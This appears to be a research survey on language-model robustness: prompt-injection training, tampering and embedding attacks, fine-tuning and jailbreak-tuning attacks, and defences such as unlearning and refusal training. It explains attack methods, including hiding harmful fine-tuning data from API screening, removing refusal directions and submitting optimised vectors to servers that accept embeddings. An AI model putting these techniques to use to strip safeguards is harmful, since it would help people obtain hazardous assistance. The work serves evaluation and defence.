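A prompt injection hides a hostile instruction in material that an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. The model should complete the user's task and ignore the instruction. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that continuous attacks did not help in training models to do this.

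One experiment adapted Meta-SecAlign, an existing defence that uses DPO on examples with simple, fixed injections. It added ten free vectors to each injection and optimised them for five or ten steps to make Llama 3.1 8B follow the injection. The vectors were placed at random points in the injection, in a gap between sentences, or at the end. With five steps, the trained models followed 7.0%, 3.3% and 4.4% of the test injections, respectively, and with ten steps 4.4%, 2.2% and 2.2%. The model trained on fixed text followed 1.8%, fewer than any of the others.

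The comparison looks different next to the rest of their results. The last three columns show adaptive attacks, in which a language model searches for wording that works on the particular model under test:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed injections | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Fixed text, DPO | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
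| Continuous attacks, DPO | 2.2% to 7.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Optimised text, DPO | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Optimised text, SecPO | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

The baseline score of 1.8% on fixed injections is a poor standard for robustness, because adaptive attacks succeeded almost every time against the model that achieved it. Training on optimised text with the same DPO loss cut the success rate of those attacks to about a third or less. However, the resulting model scored 2.3% on fixed injections, slightly worse than the best continuous versions, so it would also have failed the comparison with the baseline that they failed. Nobody knows how the continuous versions would do against adaptive attacks.

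Training with vectors between sentences and ten steps lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 46.7% to 25.9%, whereas training on optimised text left it at 46.2%. The perturbation is a plausible cause of this damage, which the baseline doesn't explain. CAT moves existing embeddings by a few percent of their length, but Chen and colleagues inserted new vectors and mention no size limit. At their learning rate, ten steps can move each number in a vector by roughly 0.005. Dubey and colleagues' noise measurements imply that a typical number in this model's embeddings is about 0.008, so the vectors could move by more than half the length of an embedding.

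The training loss may also have contributed. Ordinary DPO keeps the model close to a frozen, insecure copy that has received the same injected text. The SecPO loss gives the frozen copy the clean text instead, much as CAPO gives it the unperturbed request. Chen and colleagues ran the continuous versions only with ordinary DPO and don't say whether the frozen copy also received the adversarial vectors. If it did, they used the arrangement that Xhonneux and colleagues had found unstable.

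Prompt injection is also harder to train against than jailbreaks in one respect. A model trained against jailbreaks can give the same refusal to every forbidden request and to anything that resembles one. Against prompt injection, it must still answer the user, and the hidden instruction is often harmless, such as a request for an anagram, so the model has to judge an instruction by its source instead of its content. Most of the injections that still worked against the SecPO models were presented as necessary steps in the user's task. Like PAP, they rely on persuasive wording, and training on small perturbations of the vectors gave only partial protection against PAP. Continuous training would therefore probably have left many of the adaptive injections working, even with a smaller perturbation and a better loss.

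## Predicting vulnerability to text attacks from tampering attacks

A developer who tests a model with text attacks learns only about the prompts that those attacks tried. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, so no search can cover them all. If the best attack tested obtains a harmful answer to 10% of requests, the rate under the strongest possible attack is at least 10% and could be 100%. More testing can raise this lower bound but can't establish an upper bound.

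Text attacks can succeed far more often than they did in a defence's original tests. In the tests published with the circuit-breaker defence, GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests to the rerouted Llama 3 model. The following year, Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against the same defence, also using only text. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined whether tampering attacks could have revealed such weaknesses earlier.

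### Testing beyond the expected load

Che and colleagues propose testing language models against attackers with more power than the models' users will have, much as engineers design a building to hold several times the expected weight because they can't foresee every load. Users of an open-weight model already have this power, since they can change its activations and weights. A company that offers a model only through an API can run tampering attacks itself or let an outside institute run them, because it holds the weights. If the model withstands these attacks, it should be even harder to break with text.

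In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study, Casper (2025) goes further and argues that resistance to brief fine-tuning could support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) for a closed model. For open-weight models, he claims only that such a case would probably be no worse than the existing alternatives.

The building analogy is imperfect because a floor that holds three tonnes will also hold one, whereas a model that withstands one kind of attack may not withstand another. In principle, embedding attacks include every text attack of the same length, but real ones find only some of the vectors that would work, and a norm bound can exclude the embeddings of most other tokens. Fine-tuning doesn't include text attacks at all, since it changes the weights rather than the prompt. Only experiments can show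 whether results from tampering attacks carry over to text attacks.

### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods, including RMU, ELM and representation rerouting, to make Llama 3 8B forget the biology covered by WMDP. They saved eight checkpoints at even intervals during each method's training and later released all 64. A 65th model came from the developers of TAR (tamper attack resistance), a method that trains a model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks.

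They attacked each model in eleven ways. The first five attacks in this table change only text, and the other six are tampering attacks:

| Attack | What it changes | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | The prompt, using gradients | 5,120 to 25,600 |
| AutoPrompt | The prompt, using gradients | 2,560 to 12,800 |
| PAIR | The prompt, using a second language model | 1,920 |
| BEAST | The prompt, using beam search | 630 |
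| Handwritten prompt | The prompt | 0 |
| Embedding attack | Embeddings of a fixed instruction | 600 |
| Activation attack | Layer-5 activations of the same instruction | 600 |
| Pruning | Sets 15% of the weights to zero | 224 |
| Benign fine-tuning | Small added matrices, trained on Wikipedia text | 1 to 16 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Small added matrices, trained on biology papers | 1 to 16 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights, trained on biology papers | 1 to 16 |

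(The paper's listed settings include fine-tuning runs of 25 and 50 steps, so the last three figures seem too low.)

Each attack had to use the same change for every question, so that it could not supply the answers. The embedding attack, for example, makes a norm-bounded change to the sentence that introduces every test question. The handwritten prompt presents the questions as part of an answer key that experts have checked.

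None of the text attacks were used to train the models, so Che and colleagues treat them as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet. They may be rather weak stand-ins, because the number of passes implies that GCG ran for only 10 to 50 steps, compared with the 500 that Zou and colleagues used when they introduced it.

A second, smaller experiment tested refusal instead of unlearning. It used nine published versions of Llama 3 8B, including the original chat model, the circuit-breaker version and one trained with latent adversarial training. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was an "uncensored" model meant to comply with everything.

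### What text attacks missed in the rerouted model

The original Llama 3 answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Representation rerouting lowered its accuracy to 26%, almost the 25% expected from guessing. The best of the five text attacks raised accuracy to 28%, recovering about 5% of the loss, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, recovering 91%.

A developer who ran only the text attacks would have had good reason to think that the unlearning had worked. The rerouted model also kept its other abilities, as its unlearning score shows:

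score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25)

General ability is a weighted average of three benchmarks, with half the weight on MT-Bench because it tests whether a model can write fluently. For the rerouted model, WMDP accuracy fell by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01. The score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96, where 1 would be ideal. It was the highest of any method, using the best checkpoint from each:

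| Method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
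| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

TAR was the only method that resisted tampering well, but both the TAR model and the gradient difference model could barely write fluent text.

RMU looks safer than rerouting after tampering (a score of 0.57 against 0.66) but less safe under text attacks (0.34 against 0.28). The result of the most successful tampering attack therefore doesn't predict which of these two models is easier to break with text attacks.

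### Attacks that succeed on the same models

The weaker tampering attacks are more useful for predicting how models compare. For each model i, Che and colleagues recorded how much a tampering attack raised WMDP accuracy (tᵢ) and how much the best of the five text attacks raised it (sᵢ). They then computed the correlation across the 65 models, giving each one a weight wᵢ equal to its unlearning score:

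r = Σ wᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ wᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)² · Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Here t̄ and s̄ are weighted averages. The weights keep broken models, such as the one trained with TAR, from having much influence on the result.

Embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning all tended to be more successful on the models where text attacks were more successful. The reported p-values are close to zero, but they assume independent data points, and eight checkpoints from one training run are far from independent. Che and colleagues therefore use the p-values only as a rough guide.

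Correlations between pairs of text attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, while those involving tampering attacks varied more and were generally weaker. The result of one text attack is therefore usually a better predictor of another text attack's result than the result of a tampering attack is.

Using checkpoints may also have inflated the correlations between tampering and text attacks. Suppose an early checkpoint still scores 0.65 on WMDP and a late one scores 0.26. No attack can raise the first score by much, because the model has unlearned so little, whereas any successful attack can raise the second by a lot. The two kinds of attack would then appear related even if they worked in different ways. Weighting by unlearning score gives early checkpoints little weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

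### Three components and eleven attacks

If all the attacks exploited the same few weaknesses, a few numbers per model should be enough to predict how it would fare against each attack. Che and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of attacks along which the models differ most. Three components explained 89% of the variation in attack success. For eleven unrelated attacks whose success varied equally, three components would explain only about 27%.

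Che and colleagues describe this as a low-dimensional robustness subspace and take it as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. The 89% figure probably overstates the evidence for this. The method gives more influence to attacks whose results vary more, and Che and colleagues describe centring the data but not putting the attacks on a common scale. The best tampering attacks raised accuracy by up to 0.47 and the best text attacks by no more than 0.14, so the two attacks that fine-tune on biology papers could alone account for much of the variation. Consistent with this, the first component mainly separates those two attacks from the other nine.

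In a clustering analysis, attacks with similar algorithms mostly ended up in the same group, but pruning and benign fine-tuning behaved like the text attacks that use no gradients. LoRA and full fine-tuning differed more from each other than text attacks differed from activation attacks.

### Predicting the worst text attack

An evaluator can try only some of the attacks that exist, so Che and colleagues also measured how well results from a few attacks predict the worst case. They fitted linear regressions that estimate a model's result under the most successful text attack from its results under a small set of attacks. They tested each regression on models from an unlearning method left out of the fitting, which is a good safeguard against the similarity between checkpoints.

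The best regression using three text attacks to predict the worst-case success of text attacks reached an R² of 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction. The best R² rose to 0.82 when the inputs could also include tampering attacks. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of text attacks.

Part of the gain may come from having more combinations to choose from. Five text attacks can form 10 sets of three, and adding the six tampering attacks raises that to 165. The 165 sets include the original 10, so the best result can't be lower, and it would probably be somewhat higher even if the tampering attacks added nothing useful.

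The gain may also be an underestimate. GCG and AutoPrompt, the two strongest text attacks, use similar algorithms, and their results had a correlation of 0.88, so when one was the worst case, the other was already a good predictor. A truly new text attack might resemble the existing ones less, in which case tampering attacks would add more to the prediction.

The predictions are too coarse to rank good defences. The most accurate set of three attacks (BEAST, PAIR and the embedding attack) had a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points, but for five of the eight best checkpoints, the most successful text attack raised accuracy by only one or two points.

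### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

The success of fine-tuning on biology papers doesn't closely track the success of text attacks, but fine-tuning nearly always does at least as well. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 unlearned models. In the refusal experiment, it did so on eight of the nine.

This result is not guaranteed. Fine-tuning is very good at restoring a suppressed ability, but the exceptions suggest that a helpful prompt can improve a model's answers more when nothing is suppressed. Among the refusal models, a text attack did better than tampering only on the uncensored one, which had no safeguard to remove. Similarly, the best text attack raised the original Llama 3 from 0.70 to 0.75 on WMDP, while no tampering attack got it above 0.71.

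Fine-tuning on the forget set could also overestimate what a text attacker can achieve, because it may teach the model the material again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) recommends that tests of unlearning add as little information as possible, whether through prompts or weight changes. This risk matters less for a cautious estimate, which should err on the high side. New learning also can't explain most of the recovery. In one attack, a single gradient step on 64 texts from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

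The greater difficulty is that every usable model failed the tampering test. If text attacks can do no more than fine-tuning, a model that resists fine-tuning should also resist text attacks, but one that doesn't may or may not resist them. The six unlearned models that could still write well scored between 0.57 and 0.71 after the best tampering attack. All six therefore failed, although the best text attack raised their accuracy by anywhere from 1 to 14 points. The safety case that Casper describes needs a model that passes the test, and he says in the same talk that the best current defences withstand only dozens of fine-tuning examples.

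### Attacks that the evaluators had not seen

Two further tests are closer to what an evaluator faces when an attack is unknown. The first used a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute. The co-authors at the institute knew how it worked, but the others had no access to it. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, fewer than before.

The correlations were also weaker. Che and colleagues report that pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated clearly with the institute's attack, but they don't report this for embedding and activation attacks. The link between embedding attacks and text attacks is therefore best established for well-known text attacks, which evaluators can run themselves.

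The institute also supplied a different test of hazardous biology knowledge. Models that did well on WMDP tended to do well on it (r = 0.64), so Che and colleagues first subtracted the part of each result that the WMDP score predicted. Success in tampering with a model on WMDP was only weakly related to what remained, except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. They conclude that tampering results can be informative about new attacks on the same task, but not necessarily about new tasks.

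The second private attack was Cascade, a Haize Labs algorithm that holds a conversation over several turns. It was tested on the nine refusal models. Tampering attacks were more successful on the models where Cascade was more successful, but their success rates were usually lower than Cascade's. This is the clearest failure of the cautious estimate, and it involves the kind of attack that real users are likely to try. The tampering attacks allowed only one turn, so an evaluator could try to get a higher estimate by fine-tuning a model first and then running the conversation.

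The refusal experiment tested only nine models, so it supports few other conclusions. It showed no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of the best of the five single-turn text attacks. But with nine independent points, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Three components explained 96% of the variation in attack success, which is less notable because nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways.

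### Comparing the estimates with other text attacks

The text attacks in the study by Che and colleagues all date from 2024 or earlier. Results from other studies give a rough idea of how accurate the estimates would have been for different attacks. Jang and colleagues raised an ELM model's accuracy to 57.3% by putting irrelevant Hindi text before the questions. That is far above the 38% reached by the best of Che and colleagues' five text attacks on ELM, and below the 71% reached by tampering. The original models' scores differed slightly between the two studies, so the set-ups were not identical.

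RMU shows the same pattern. Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% with an optimised text prefix designed for RMU, though on Zephyr, a different base model. On the RMU version of Llama 3, the best of the five general-purpose text attacks reached 34%, and tampering reached 57%. For both RMU and ELM, a text attack outside those five came closer to the tampering result than to the best result of the five, though for ELM the difference was modest. These two examples suggest that the large gap between text and tampering attacks is partly due to weak text attacks, but they can't establish a rule, especially since text attacks were already doing best on these two methods.

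It is also unclear how far the findings apply beyond Llama 3 8B, the base of every model in both experiments. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently and that tampering and text attacks may work through different mechanisms. For example, a larger model might follow elaborate prompts better, which would help text attacks but not necessarily fine-tuning attacks.

Tampering tests became more systematic in 2026, but mainly as a way to measure the risks of open-weight models. *TamperBench* (2026) runs fine-tuning and activation attacks on 21 open-weight models, because earlier papers used attacks and metrics too different for their defences to be compared. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tests 11 models from four families using fine-tuning alone. Every 100 steps, it multiplies each model's error rate on WMDP biology by its average accuracy on general benchmarks,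 then combines these products over the whole 500-step attack. A high result means that the model kept answering questions about hazardous biology incorrectly but stayed useful for other purposes.

Dahlgren and Muhamed's ranking includes two defended versions of Llama 3 8B that Li, Han and colleagues had tested against text attacks by human red-teamers. Latent adversarial training did slightly better than representation rerouting against fine-tuning, scoring 0.321 compared with 0.297. It did much worse against the red-teamers, who succeeded on 75.4% of requests, compared with 51.7% for rerouting. The small difference under fine-tuning could be due to chance, because Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per benchmark. Their test also measures biology knowledge, whereas the red-teamers were trying to overcome refusal. Even so, an evaluator who had used the fine-tuning result to choose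 between these defences for a hosted model would probably have picked the one that the red-teamers broke more often.

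## Embedding attacks compared with fine-tuning

Anyone who can run an embedding attack on a model can also change its weights. Fine-tuning takes similar hardware and skills, and the resulting model complies with harmful requests typed as ordinary text. An embedding attack therefore adds to the risk of an open-weight model only if it takes fewer resources, works better or gets past safeguards that stop fine-tuning. Two experiments compared the attacks directly, with opposite results.

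### Universal vectors and a short fine-tuning run

In their 2024 preprint, Schwinn and colleagues optimised universal vectors for Llama 2 on 130 AdvBench requests and tested them on the other 390. They also fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 conversations chosen from Anthropic's public red-teaming data for their especially harmful replies. They used QLoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights frozen at reduced precision.

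Measured by keyword matching, the fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of requests. The embedding attack reached the same rate after 30 optimisation steps and 93.6% after 90. It also needed "significantly less memory (25%)", which could mean a quarter as much or a quarter less. It required only requests and affirmative openings as training data, without any harmful replies.

The embedding attack's lead of 4.8 percentage points over fine-tuning depends on when the optimisation stops. The final vectors succeeded on at most 89.7% of the test requests, only three or four more requests than fine-tuning. The 93.6% success rate presumably comes from an earlier, better point in the optimisation, whereas the fine-tuning attack had a single end point. The affirmative opening supplied with the vectors may also explain some of their successes.

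The fine-tuning attack was probably much weaker than it could have been. On one graphics processor, 50 steps of ten conversations make five passes through the 100 examples, and Schwinn and colleagues report only this configuration. Their toxicity classifier rated the fine-tuned model's replies as significantly less toxic than Llama 2's replies under the embedding attack.

### Forty trials for each fine-tuning attack

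The 21 models in *TamperBench* have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and include five defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The benchmark's developers ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, using a search program to vary the learning rate, the prompt format and the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024). They discarded trials in which accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by more than 10%, then reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. These are the averages for the six attacks that train on harmful examples:

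| Fine-tuning attack | Change to the training data or method | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Adds a claim of educational purpose | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all weights | 0.82 |
| LoRA | Trains small added matrices | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Adds a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Multilingual | Translates the examples into French | 0.76 |
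| Jailbreak-tuning, style | Adds a neutral remark about the context | 0.76 |

The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the strongest attack on each undefended model of that size scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller test, greater size gave no protection from fine-tuning, as LoRA scored 0.93 on Llama 3 70B and 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

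The limit on lost ability is needed because a search for harmfulness alone can select a setting that badly damages the model's abilities. Without the limit, the most harmful setting for one model cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. However, the limit is imprecise because each test used only 140 questions. Llama 3 8B answers about 45% of them correctly, so a relative drop of 10% is about six questions, which is roughly the sampling error.

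### Jailbreak-tuning

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that produced the highest average. The attacker adds the same jailbreak text to every harmful request in the training data, and the model learns to comply whenever that text appears. The attacker then includes the text in requests when using the model. In the competing-objectives version, the text appeals to the model's training to be helpful.

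Murphy and colleagues designed the attack to target closed models that customers can fine-tune through an API. Some providers screen the training data, so the researchers hid 100 harmful examples among 4,900 harmless ones. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, the harmful examples alone gave a StrongREJECT score of about 0.35, and adding a remark about the style of the answer at least doubled it. The competing-objectives version came close to the maximum score on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models in a follow-up test kept their MMLU scores.

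An attacker who holds the weights has no filter to evade. *TamperBench* ran jailbreak-tuning with 1,350 harmful examples and no harmless ones, and it beat LoRA by an average of only 0.03. Similarly, Murphy and colleagues found that all the variants approached the same maximum on two small open-weight models once training was heavy enough. Jailbreak-tuning therefore seems to help most when an attacker can submit only a little harmful data.

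### Why the two comparisons disagree

Keyword matching ignores the quality of a reply, which StrongREJECT includes in its score. If a model complied with every request and its answers were rated 4 out of 5 for specificity and 4 out of 5 for convincingness, its success rate would be 100% but its StrongREJECT score would be only 0.75. Schwinn and colleagues print three sample replies, one of which answers a question about one crime with a guide to another. Keyword matching would count that reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase.

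This effect can be large, as when Li, Fung and colleagues re-ran the appended-vector attack on Llama 3.2. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also did well when a judge model scored the replies in the conference version of *Soft Prompt Threats*. That version counted the best of 20 replies, whereas *TamperBench* doesn't mention repeated replies in its description of the embedding attack.

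Each study also tested a different attack more thoroughly. Schwinn and colleagues checked the embedding attack at many points and ran one short fine-tuning attack. The benchmark's developers searched 40 settings for every fine-tuning attack but used only one for the embedding attack (20 vectors, 100 steps and a step size of 0.001). They took this setting from the re-evaluation of circuit breakers, which had tested only versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

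A single step size is unlikely to suit all 21 models, because the scale of their embeddings differs so much. The noise measurements of Dubey and colleagues imply that a typical number in an embedding is about 0.002 for Mistral-7B, 0.008 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.024 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. One step would move a number by about half its typical size in Mistral-7B and by about 4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A search over step sizes might have improved the embedding attack considerably.

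The developers skipped that search because each run of the embedding attack cost seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning attack. An attacker would pay the same. *TamperBench* is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning achieves more for the same money when the attacker has many requests, but weak evidence about how effective a well-tuned embedding attack could be.

### Cost per request

Schwinn and colleagues say their attack takes less compute than fine-tuning, while the benchmark's developers found that it took much more. Both can be right, because Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set of vectors for all requests, whereas the high compute use in the benchmark suggests a new optimisation for each request. Fine-tuning takes a fixed amount of compute, after which each request takes no more than ordinary use.

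The ratio gives a rough break-even point. If the embedding attack run covered all 313 requests in the full StrongREJECT set, embedding attacks would take less time than one fine-tuning run for up to about 40 requests. If it covered the 60-request version that Murphy and colleagues used, the limit would be eight. An embedding attack could save time for someone with a single question, but fine-tuning would be better for anyone who wants a general-purpose assistant without safeguards.

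Fine-tuning also takes little compute in absolute terms. Murphy and colleagues' fine-tuning jobs on open-weight models took about 15 minutes on H100 GPUs. In their standard mixture, 98% of the examples were harmless text, which an attacker with the weights could leave out. As few as ten harmful examples were enough to remove almost all refusals.

The memory advantage of embedding attacks depends on the kind of fine-tuning they are compared with. Full fine-tuning has to store a gradient and usually two further numbers for every weight, whereas an embedding attack stores them only for its vectors. QLoRA avoids most of this memory use by freezing the original weights. The memory saving that Schwinn and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from differences in batch size and text length.

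### Sharing the result

Adversarial vectors work only while someone feeds them to the model, which goes back to refusing once they are removed. A fine-tuned model keeps its new behaviour, and its users need no special software or knowledge of the attack. They can use it in an ordinary chat window or build it into an agent that takes many steps on its own.

Attack vectors are easier to send than fine-tuned weights. A universal attack on Llama 2 can consist of a single vector of 4,096 numbers, which takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, while the model's weights take up about 13 gigabytes. The recipient needs an identical or closely related model and software that accepts embeddings. LoRA narrows the difference in size because an attacker can share only the small added matrices, which others can combine with the original weights.

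An embedding attack also leaves no altered model behind. This could matter to an attacker who has temporary access to someone else's server and wants to avoid changing its files, but it offers no advantage on the attacker's own computer.

### Better answers and new knowledge

A fine-tuning example contains a full answer, so the loss covers the whole reply, whereas in most embedding attacks it covers only the opening. This may help explain why fine-tuning scores so well on StrongREJECT. In *TamperBench*, the chat version of Llama 3 8B refused only 10% of requests after malicious tampering, and its answers averaged 4.82 out of 5 for how specific they were and 4.75 for how convincing.

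Neither rating shows that the answers are true, and a tampered model is still limited by what it learned in training. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing.

Fine-tuning can extend those limits. An attacker can train a model on technical papers, worked solutions or records of successful computer attacks, and the model may learn facts and skills it can apply to new questions. A vector can also encode a long text, but the attacker must already have that text and could paste it into the prompt instead.

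Many attackers may not need this advantage. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out that models already learn much harmful material in pretraining, so malicious fine-tuning often only removes refusals. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals can choose between the two methods mainly on cost and convenience. Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that unlearning has suppressed, though embedding attacks have recovered some of it too.

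### Avoiding defences that expect training

An embedding attack could offer something extra if a defence blocked fine-tuning but not attacks that leave the weights alone. SEAM, one of two defences that Kuo and colleagues tested, is designed to make harmful training damage the model. Let L_harm be the loss on harmful answers and L_retain the loss on harmless ones. SEAM includes the term

cos(∇L_harm, ∇L_retain)

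where both gradients are with respect to the weights. Minimising this term makes the gradients point in opposite directions, so a training step that improves harmful answers makes harmless ones worse. An embedding attack takes no steps in the weights and would not set off this mechanism.

Kuo and colleagues did not try embedding attacks, but they tried two others that need no training. One prefilled a stock affirmative opening. The other removed a refusal direction from the weights of one layer. The second defence was TAR. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, and the second is the rate on AdvBench:

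| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | No attack | Prefilling | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% / 5% | 20% / 10% | 85% / 97% |
| SEAM | 2% / 0% | 6% / 7% | 73% / 96% |
| TAR | 5% / 4% | 9% / 13% | 26% / 62% |

The last column counts a request as broken if any of 96 edits succeeded, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. When Kuo and colleagues used a separate set of requests to choose a single edit, that edit still broke the SEAM model on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests. The same procedure broke the TAR model on 6% and 30%, respectively. TAR's resistance to the full search is harder to judge, because the paper gives the attack's success rate on a third benchmark, HarmBench, as 33% in one table and 77% in another.

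*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar weakness in three models, including a version of Llama 3.2 with a self-destructive safeguard. Its attacks either combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling or removed the refusal direction. They substantially increased the rate of harmful replies.

These results suggest that an embedding attack might succeed where fine-tuning fails. They also show that removing a refusal direction would be a simpler alternative.

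Few defences resist fine-tuning well enough for this to matter. An earlier version of the *TamperBench* paper named Triplet, an extension of circuit breakers, as the leading defence. After malicious attacks, the Triplet model refused 38% of requests, compared with 15% for the undefended model. The paper's current version uses stronger attacks, with more harmful data. After these, the Triplet, circuit-breaker and latent-adversarial models refused about 9% to 13% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

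Defences can still help against a limited attacker. The benchmark's developers tuned one defence, Booster, against a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. The StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength LoRA, every defended model in that experiment scored at least 0.82. Such a defence might protect a company's fine-tuning API, where the provider can restrict the data and the number of steps, but someone with the weights can train for longer.

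### Servers that accept embeddings

People who don't run a model themselves could also carry out embedding attacks if a server let them submit vectors. Several widely used programs have this feature. The documentation for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, describes a setting that lets users send embeddings in place of text (vLLM's *prompt embeds*). Another page explains how to place embeddings inside chat messages, in which case the server adds the usual chat formatting around them.

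NVIDIA's *prompt embeddings* guide describes the same feature in Dynamo, its software for running models across many machines, and gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B. NVIDIA's NIM servers also accept embeddings, and so does a version of vLLM for Amazon's AI chips, according to AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* (updated in June 2026).

The feature has ordinary uses. NVIDIA suggests converting confidential prompts into embeddings before sending them to the server, and storing the embeddings of frequently used prompts to avoid recomputing them. AWS mentions passing on vectors that another system, such as an image encoder, has already computed.

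The operator has to enable the feature in vLLM and Dynamo, and these guides describe server software, so they don't show that any public service accepts vectors from its customers. vLLM's documentation advises operators to enable the feature only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. It doesn't mention that correctly shaped vectors could overcome a model's refusals.

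An attacker would still need to find the vectors, and these servers return text but no gradients. If the server runs an unmodified open-weight model, the attacker can download the same model, optimise the vectors locally and submit them. Other people could then reuse universal vectors without running the model themselves. A model with secret weights would be much harder to attack, unless its developer had fine-tuned it from a public model and vectors optimised on the public model still worked.

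An outsider who could submit embedding vectors to someone else's server would gain some control over its replies, which fine-tuning a private copy does not provide. That could be useful if the server has private documents, connected tools or more computing power than the attacker. A filter that reads only typed prompts would miss the vectors, though the operator could still screen the replies. The architecture in NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* places a separate program in front of the model to check requests and convert text into embeddings. If the operator made that program accept only text and blocked direct access to the model, customers could not submit their own vectors.

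### Tests before release

Developers typically evaluate safety only on the original, unmodified model, according to *TamperBench*, which cites Meta's documentation for Llama 4 among its sources.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and computer security. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. The test did not include embedding attacks.

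An embedding attack would have added little to that assessment, because OpenAI assumed that attackers could remove the refusals and asked what the model could then help them do. Murphy and colleagues recommend the same approach for any model that users can fine-tune. They want developers to show that the model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

Embedding attacks are more relevant when a developer claims that refusals will survive tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing such safeguards before release by changing prompts, internal representations and weights. The *TamperBench* software includes an embedding attack, so a developer would not have to write one. The developer would still need to tune the attack's step size for the model before treating a low score as evidence of safety.
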